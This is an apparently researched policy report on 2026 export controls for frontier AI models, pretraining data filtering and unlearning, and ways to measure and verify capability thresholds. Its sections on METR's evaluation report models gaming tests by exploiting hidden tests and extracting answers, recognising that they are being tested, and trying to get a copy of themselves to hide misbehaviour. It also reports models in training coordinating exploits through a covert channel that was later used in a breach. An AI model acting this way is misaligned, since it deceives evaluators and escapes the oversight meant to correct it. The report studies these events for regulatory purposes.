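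Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick's letter cited two powers. The first lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second applies when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter mentioned that risk but did not explain how such users would use the models. The letter also covered every foreigner in the world, including citizens of allied countries, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

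The order reached people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the country, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, showing controlled chip designs to a Canadian engineer in California counts as an export to Canada. Greenberg Traurig warns that an AI company's customer might also breach the rule if its software automatically passed a foreign employee's request to a controlled model.

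The rule clearly covers a foreign employee who can open the model's weights file, but it is much less clear that it covers a customer who types a question and gets an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the customer never sees the model's weights, design or source code, and that BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had also treated the remote use of software as outside export control.

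The government could answer that customers can extract some of a model's ability by distillation. Harvard Law Review replies that the deemed-export rule exempts finished software programs, even though a skilled person can work backwards from one to something like its source code. The comparison with software is legally sound, but distilling a model may be more practical than reconstructing a large program.

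Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers a different legal argument, that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and software for cyberattacks can be such an item. On this reading, a working exploit might need a licence, while a corrected payroll program would not. The legality of the order would then depend partly on how well Anthropic's filters worked, because the government could justify blocking all foreign access only if it believed that they could not separate the two kinds of answer.

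On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Fable 5 with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later.

### The dispute over the bypass

The government's supporters faulted Anthropic. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, claimed that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards in a way that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness".

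Anthropic described the same finding as narrow. On 12 June, it said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that the flaws found this way were minor and already known. After reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

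Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they compared other models with what Amazon's researchers had found. The researchers' method may be able to find more than that. A prompt that gets Fable 5 to look for easy flaws in one program might get it to look for hard ones in another. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. An outsider could check this by trying the technique on harder code, where Fable 5 should do better than Haiku if the bypass unlocks its full ability. The government has not published such a test.

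Anthropic also objected that the same standard, applied across the industry, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That would be true if the government required every model to have safeguards that can't be bypassed, because every safeguard in use has some narrow weakness. But if the standard applied only to models as strong as Mythos 5, it would affect very few models. Lutnick's letter did not specify either standard.

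In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the order was based on a risk evaluation and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, does such assessments. Yet Anthropic claims that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since CAISI may have done those tests after 12 June, or officials may have thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for this model.

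Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that suitable safeguards were in place for Mythos 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The letter that ended the controls cited Anthropic's promises to find and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

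The only number in this settlement, the 99%, applies to one technique. Neither model had become less capable, and the promises concern how the company behaves. The same dispute also led to Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks.

### Two product names and no level

The licence requirement applied to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". It set no threshold for training compute, test scores or degree of uplift. A uranium exporter can measure enrichment and look up which rules apply, but another AI developer who read Lutnick's letter would have learned only that the rules applied to Anthropic. Names also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, and an order that named only Fable 5 would have left it unclear whether the new version needed a licence.

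On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask what "principled distinctions" the department draws between advanced models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, have the same ability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and what criteria would lead it to lift the restriction. They requested answers by 26 June. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that day, and the passages quoted by Axios and in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* mention "significant progress" and a commitment to future protocols, but no level that a model must stay below.

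Lutnick's first letter treated Fable 5, the safeguarded version, exactly like the less restricted Mythos 5. A reasonable argument for this is that the two share the same weights, so anyone with an easy and general way past Fable 5's safeguards would effectively have Mythos 5. A cautious regulator might therefore judge a model by what it can do without safeguards. But if GPT-5.5 could do everything in Amazon's demonstration, as Anthropic reports, that principle would have covered it too. The principle also doesn't explain why Commerce later released the two versions separately.

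For four days at the end of June, approved organisations could use Mythos 5 while nobody could use Fable 5. The nuclear equivalent would be licensing bomb-grade uranium for selected sites while banning reactor fuel. The decision makes more sense as a judgement about customers, because the government had a list of everyone who could use Mythos 5, whereas anyone could buy Fable 5. It drew the line between users, as Anthropic and OpenAI do when they vet them, but officials now had a say in who was on the list.

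OpenAI received similar treatment without an export order. It had shown the government what its GPT-5.6 models could do. At the government's request, it released them on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. Mayer Brown quotes the company as calling this a "short-term step" towards wider release, and the public launch followed in July. Altman said the process wasn't quite "optimal".

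The request to the other developer shows that the government was not concerned only about Anthropic, which weakens the suspicion that the June order was simply a punishment. There was some basis for that suspicion, since the defence department had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order. Still, no published measurement explains why Anthropic faced penalties while the other developer received a request.

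### Knowledge as ore

On 15 June, the Chinese technology site TMTPost claimed in a commentary's headline that export controls were starting to treat the most advanced models like enriched uranium. The writer, who uses the name Jinduan, argues that the two are alike because both are concentrated. Uranium ore is spread through the Earth's crust and attracts little attention, but governments guard the enriched form closely. Similarly, nobody restricts the programming and reasoning skills scattered among engineers, or the knowledge in open-source code, technical forums and research papers. Jinduan argues that the threat comes from compressing all of this into one model that anyone can use with a single prompt.

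This is a better argument than the usual claim that AI is as powerful as a bomb, a comparison CIA director John Ratcliffe made on the day the controls ended. It explains how a model can be dangerous even if every fact in it is public. Without the model, a beginner who wants to attack a network would have to find the relevant material, judge which parts are right and combine them. The model has already done much of that work, just as an enrichment plant has already removed most of the U-238 from reactor fuel.

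But concentration does not explain why the order covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, since those two models also compress an enormous amount of scattered knowledge. An enrichment plant concentrates one isotope, which an inspector can measure, whereas a model concentrates thousands of skills, most of them harmless. Jinduan expects that within ten years governments will measure a model's "abundance" as precisely as they measure U-235, using its size, its depth of reasoning and its ability to generalise across subjects, and that export controls will apply automatically above a set threshold. But those three properties, like training compute, do not show what a model is for.

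Jinduan also notes that weights, unlike uranium, can cross a border without passing through customs, so the government had to cut off the service at its source. It could not have done that with an open-weight model.

### Rules up to December 2026

Mayer Brown suggested how BIS could turn the June order into a clear limit for all developers. Once BIS had identified the technical parameters that worried it, it could publish them in a temporary category of the control list. Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models. For now, he pointed to an executive order of 2 June, under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part, so a developer that declines risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.

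The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a major rule on chips in November. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop foreign companies from renting computing power that they are not allowed to buy. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau and certain other countries. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, which would take about ten months to perform 10^25 operations at the speed the European Commission assumes.

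The same rule removed the only numerical threshold for models from the export regulations, the 10^26 licence requirement that the administration had already disowned. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) dates its formal end to 19 November. Neither that summary nor WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) mentions a replacement criterion for models, but WilmerHale reports that the rule gives BIS a further power to send "is informed" letters.

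Congress has not settled whether remote use counts as an export either. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, but WilmerHale notes that the bill has not become law. BIS had asked for the bill, which suggests that the bureau doubted its existing powers were enough.

Foreign customers have a reason to avoid American models. Some European lawmakers called the shutdown a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. If many customers switch to open-weight models, fewer requests will pass through a service that any government or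 developer can filter or shut off.

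## Models trained without the dangerous knowledge

A developer could still make an open-weight model safer by never teaching it the dangerous material. Of all the candidates, a model like this comes closest to low-enriched uranium, because its weights lack the dangerous knowledge. Someone who copied the weights would have to teach the model what its developer left out, much as a thief with reactor fuel would have to enrich it further.

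*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that language models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on trillions of tokens. A developer who wants a model to lack knowledge of a subject can leave text about it out of pretraining, confine what the model learns from that text to a removable part of the model, or try to erase the knowledge afterwards.

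### Erasing knowledge from a finished model

Erasing knowledge from a finished model, called unlearning, takes the fewest resources of these methods and is the least durable. The developer trains the model a little more so that it does badly on one subject. A widely used version, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity on text about that subject and preserves it on other text.

Much of the knowledge seems to survive this treatment. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied RMU to Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. RMU lowered the model's score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, from 83.2% to 44.1%. After 250 million tokens of further training that wasn't meant to restore the knowledge, the score rose to 78.3%.

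### Filtering the text: Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model stays ignorant for longer if it never sees text containing the dangerous knowledge. They trained several models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more instructions and specialist material.

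To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological threats. A program then searched every training document for these terms and kept those with fewer than two, about 92% of the total. In the two-stage version, a small classifier trained on 198,184 examples checked the rest and removed those it scored as dangerous. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

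The filter was deliberately crude. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that it found 98% of the targeted documents, but that only 44% of what it flagged was on target; the rest was harmless. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed tokens by training on some of the remaining text twice.

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. Filtering also lowered the score on the multiple-choice test, but by less than circuit breaking, a method that developers apply after training. Outside biology, the filtered models showed no net loss in general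 knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on text about biological threats, in four runs of up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Further training on Wikipedia articles also failed to restore the missing biology, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the safeguards added after training.

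To save compute, the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio. The models were therefore weak, and even the unfiltered one was nowhere near dangerous.

### Finer filters

An otherwise harmless document may contain one paragraph on a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. Filtering whole documents only made a model as bad as an unfiltered one trained with a 30th of the compute. The token-filtered model was slightly worse at biology but not noticeably worse at other sciences or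 the humanities. It also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered model, which is some reassurance that a model can decline questions on a subject it does not know.

The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model had learned about medicine, not how hard it was to teach it afterwards. To catch up with the unfiltered model, the token-filtered model needed about 13 times as much medical text as a model treated with RMU. A document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model.

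In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. Once every 50 training steps, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. Their model, which had about a billion parameters, needed further training on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. General text prediction barely suffered, and biology suffered slightly more than under filtering alone. On medical exam questions, though, the advantage over token filtering disappeared by the end of the further training.

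### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering produces a single model, so a company that also wanted to serve vetted virologists would have to train a second one. Shilov and colleagues tried to get both models from one training run by reserving a small share of the weights for one subject. When the training text is about that subject, only the reserved weights change. When it is clearly about something else, the developer switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero to remove knowledge of the subject.

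This method removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, and slowed learning on other subjects by 6%. The model then needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, about as many as a model trained on data with the biology text filtered out (85–92 million) and far more than a model treated with RMU (13 million).

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The developer can keep or remove each one, so one training run gives 16 possible models. In the paper's comparison, training five filtered models separately took five times as much compute. In models of up to five billion parameters, removing a module worked about as well as filtering, with little loss of general performance.

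The modular approach also worked better than filtering when some of the text was unlabelled, as it would be in any real collection. When half of the text had no labels, a filtered model was as good at the forbidden subjects as an unfiltered one trained with 85% of the compute. The modular model was as good as an unfiltered one trained with 60%, so it still had substantial ability in those subjects.

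If Anthropic had built Fable 5 this way, it could have kept the cyber and biology modules on a few well-guarded servers, and a thief who copied the public version would not have got Mythos 5. Anthropic took part in the research, but its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used the method in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

For models that already exist, Jin and colleagues propose moving the dangerous knowledge into parts that can be removed. They tested this on Qwen3.5, which sends each token through a few of many small networks called experts. The researchers added new experts, trained the model to use them for the dangerous subject, and then removed them. This lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and changed the score on a broad knowledge test by less than three points. After the same 250 million tokens of ordinary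 training that had undone RMU, the biology score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%.

In the procedure Jin and colleagues describe, the developer does this training with the removable experts attached and cuts them out again before release. The result is good evidence that a company can keep improving such a model, but we can infer little from it about what an outsider could teach the released version.

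### Missing viruses in biological design models

Developers of biological design models already leave out some training data on purpose. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) note in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the training data for Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

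Other researchers have since shown that further training on the excluded genomes improves some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities. Nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so we don't know how much of the ability lost to filtering they restored.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, avoided this problem by training protein models both with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Leaving out the viral proteins made the largest model clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect them and left its predictions for other proteins unchanged. But further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance within 1.4 billion tokens, compared with 315 billion in the original training. For the largest model, this cost less than $80 in chip rental. That figure excludes the cost of finding the sequences,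 most of which are public.

### The remaining effort compared with uranium

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 305 million tokens of further training, about 0.055% of the 550 billion tokens in their original training. Uranium enriched to 4% still needs about a third of the total enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. By this crude comparison, the remaining share for uranium is about 600 times as large.

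The 0.055% is only a lower bound from one set of tests. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 305 million tokens and report that the models were still resisting, so full recovery by the same method would take more training, perhaps much more. Maiwald and colleagues instead treat that amount as what restores the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs about $50. The bound also applies only to the methods tested. O'Brien and colleagues think other attacks would probably get more out of their models, and a better attack might need fewer tokens.

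The two units also differ because a separative work unit is the same amount of sorting in any plant, while a token's effect depends on what the text is about. All 305 million tokens were on the missing subject, while the original 550 billion covered many subjects. It may be fairer to compare the 305 million with the text that the strictest filter removed. If the removed documents were of average length, they held about 47 billion tokens. The 305 million are 0.65% of that, which is still only about a fiftieth of the share that remains for uranium.

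The end points also differ. Uranium enriched to 90% is bomb material, but a filtered model that catches up with its unfiltered counterpart has only matched its test score. The laboratory trial with novices showed that good test scores may not lead to success in lab work.

Results from other studies vary so widely that no single percentage could serve as the AI figure:

| Study | Subject filtered out | What counts as recovery | Further training | Share of original training |
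|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | Predicting medical papers as well as an unfiltered model | 0.10 million tokens | About 0.0005% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to threats | Answering biology questions as well as an unfiltered model | No recovery reported by 305 million | More than 0.055% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | Predicting viral proteins as well as an unfiltered model | Up to 1.4 billion | Up to 0.44% |

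The highest share is about 900 times the lowest. The models differ in size and kind, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in what each team counted as recovery. A model can pick up the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it can answer questions about medicine.

It is also unclear how well filtering works in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that bigger protein models needed a larger share of their original training to recover. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for language models. The largest model in any of these filtering studies had 6.9 billion parameters, so neither trend has been tested at the scale of frontier models.

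Enrichment plants are the scarce resource in making weapons-grade uranium, but computing power is unlikely to be the scarce resource in teaching a filtered model what it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of further training could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be the bottleneck, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce and hazardous material would be harder to assemble. They may be right about unpublished laboratory knowledge, but not about viral proteins in public databases. The effort needed to restore the missing knowledge therefore depends heavily on who can get the data.

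### Supplying the knowledge from outside

A model can use facts it never learned if someone puts them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no defence they tried withstood supplied text combined with further training.

They reply that someone who can search for the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a project that draws on dozens of papers, where the hard part is choosing among them and combining what they say. A strong general model could do much of that without having been trained on the subject. The same weakness is useful in a closed service, because a company could connect the model to a restricted library for vetted users and give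 everyone else the model without it.

### Rebuilding the knowledge by reasoning

A capable model might also infer what its developers left out from the data they kept. The protein models offer some evidence of this. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, it closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting mutations in viral proteins. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so it stayed ahead.

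In the same study, however, removing some families of viruses harmed predictions mainly for those families, which suggests that the models needed data on each family and could not infer it from related ones. Reasoning can probably recover some kinds of missing knowledge better than others. A strong model might reconstruct a standard laboratory method from general biology, but it could not deduce the result of an experiment that nobody had described to it. None of these studies tested a frontier model, which would be much better at this kind of inference than the small models they used.

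### Cyber skill and programming

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training text. Much of biology fits that description, but cyber skill fits it poorly. A model can learn how programs fail from ordinary code, bug reports and patches, which it also needs to program well. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

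Roland and colleagues successfully removed cybersecurity from a model, which shows that a model can lack the literature on hacking but not that it can be good at repairing software and bad at breaking it. Their cybersecurity module learned from research papers on the subject, while general code stayed in the main part of the model, and they tested the removal by measuring how well the model predicted such papers. A developer could leave out the code as well, but many of the people who now pay for these models would have little use for one that cannot program.

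## Checking a line and how long it holds

Two laboratories that measure the enrichment of the same uranium sample should get nearly the same number. In June 2026, testers tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete on its own. From the same results, they got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how they scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. Such a wide spread makes it hard for any line based on ability to pass the last two of the five tests, which are whether somebody can detect a crossing in time and whether the line stays valid as the technology improves.

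### One model, three measurements

The testers were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. They were estimating the length of task, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. METR (2026) counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a method that the task ruled out. In some attempts, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

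| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. If a law had restricted models with time horizons above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below the limit by the standard method and above it by the other two. Each scoring method is defensible. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task, but stealing it takes some skill at breaking into systems, which a cyber threshold is meant to detect.

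Long tasks are also scarce. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so a few results can change the estimate a lot. METR could add more long tasks, but revising the set can change what is being estimated. METR acknowledged that its January 2026 revision did this slightly, whereas the percentage of U-235 has meant the same thing since the 1940s.

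A model's test score can be too high even when its answers are correct. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the security company Irregular's tests of a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Memorised code had contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so the score probably overstated how well the model would do on unfamiliar software. Weak elicitation, which fails to draw out a model's full ability, makes the score too low. According to CSIS, the result depends substantially on the prompts, the tools, the software around the model, the time allowed and the user's expertise. Because the errors go in both directions, a regulator can't correct for them with a fixed safety margin.

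METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI. That judgement is reasonable, but an inspector would struggle to use one like it against a developer who disagreed.

### Models that recognise a test

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and was substantially aware of its situation. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave differently in each. METR did not report that GPT-5.6 Sol hid any abilities this way, but the possibility makes a reassuring result harder to interpret.

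METR was partly reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehaviour, which suggested that it would also detect something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection. Some of the incidents OpenAI shared already show signs of this, with the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

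Testers can look for this in the text a model produces while working out its answer. OpenAI gave METR access to that text, and METR commended the company for not training the model on it, since doing so could teach a model to leave its intentions out. But an outside tester has to trust the developer's account of how it trained the model. METR concluded that conventional tests before release can't rule out evasion, and that ruling it out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

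### What an inspector would need

The evidence of a crossing is in a different place for each candidate.

| Candidate | What an inspector would need | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A register of chips and records of training runs | Runs on unregistered chips |
| Capability thresholds | The model without its safeguards, skilled testers and time | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out |
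| Safeguarded version | Access to the live service, its classifiers and its customer records | Use of stolen weights |
| Model trained without the dangerous knowledge | The weights, the training text and permission to train a copy further | Further training by anyone who downloads the model |

Checks on compute come closest to the way the IAEA accounts for uranium. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* describes how inspectors could check large training runs. Each AI chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, which would identify the weights without revealing them. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask the developer for the record of the run that produced them. They could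 then repeat short stretches of that run to check that the record is genuine.

Random sampling would work as well for chips as it does for containers of uranium, provided inspectors know about every chip and each one keeps a fingerprint nobody can forge. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and has used 1,000 of them for a secret run. By the IAEA's formula, inspectors would need to check 23 chips for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. If the company had used only 100 chips, inspectors would need to check 228.

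In the 2023 report *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker argues that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI development would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. Governments would need secure ways to check chips without exposing trade secrets, and a basic inspection system that they could expand quickly once they had the political will. A 2025 report by Baker and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describes six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them and programmes for whistleblowers. Much of this technology still needs development and testing.

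Secrecy could be a bigger obstacle than technology. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies took close technical work and a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. That risk is greater in AI inspections because an inspector with full access to a model's weights might be able to copy them, while a nuclear inspector can't take a country's uranium stockpile.

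These proposals concern projects that use thousands of chips. They would not detect someone who downloads a filtered model and teaches it the missing material on rented hardware, which cost less than $80 for the protein models. A filtered open-weight model therefore passes the detection test only until its developer publishes it, because an inspector can check what the developer left out but not what each later owner adds.

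The developer of a safeguarded version can observe when someone crosses the line. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and that it banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this partly because the requests passed through its own servers. An outside inspector would need access to the same traffic, which belongs to customers who may not want a government to read it.

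### Who can look inside a developer

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can ask for access to the model and its source code, and can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

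These powers are much stronger than METR's were. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without some of its safeguards and answered questions about risk, but a confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff to approve what METR published. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It still warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information.

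The EU's powers have limits too. The Act doesn't station inspectors inside companies, so the Commission depends heavily on what developers report and on warnings from others. The Commission also can't effectively recall an open-weight model, because people will already have copies. The US government's voluntary review of frontier models leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

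In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could watch how a company trains its models and uses them internally, which outsiders can't see by testing a finished model.

An embedded evaluator could have seen warning signs in the weeks before the July breach of Hugging Face. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI models in training received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI discovered this after the activity caused an outage, patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, the models had recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the breach. OpenAI's own staff saw some of the warning signs and carried on, so an evaluator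 would also need the authority to stop a training run or to tell someone who could.

The pledges leave that authority with the companies, which can also withdraw access, as Iran did with the IAEA. CSIS wants the government agencies that buy frontier models to require recurring evaluations, incident reports, logs that auditors can check, and a new assessment whenever a model's performance changes materially. A purchasing contract would be harder to abandon than a pledge, but it would bind only companies that sell to the government.

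### The open-weight lag as a breakout time

Even a perfectly enforced line fails once another developer publishes a model with the restricted ability. The time this takes is the closest AI counterpart to a country's breakout time to a first bomb. Inspectors who catch a nuclear breakout early give other governments a chance to stop it, whereas the AI interval usually ends when a developer lawfully launches a product. *Beyond the binary*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), points out that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

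In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) of Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones from January to May 2026. They compared models on Epoch's index of ability, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six when they required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's.

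Both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also warns that the gap can look larger than it is, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

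For cyberattacks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag directly. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

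Later measurements are similar. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gave that figure for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

A lag in months doesn't show how much ability separates open and closed models, because progress is uneven. The AISI comparison covers closed models up to February 2026, and two months later Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results couldn't predict whether open models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

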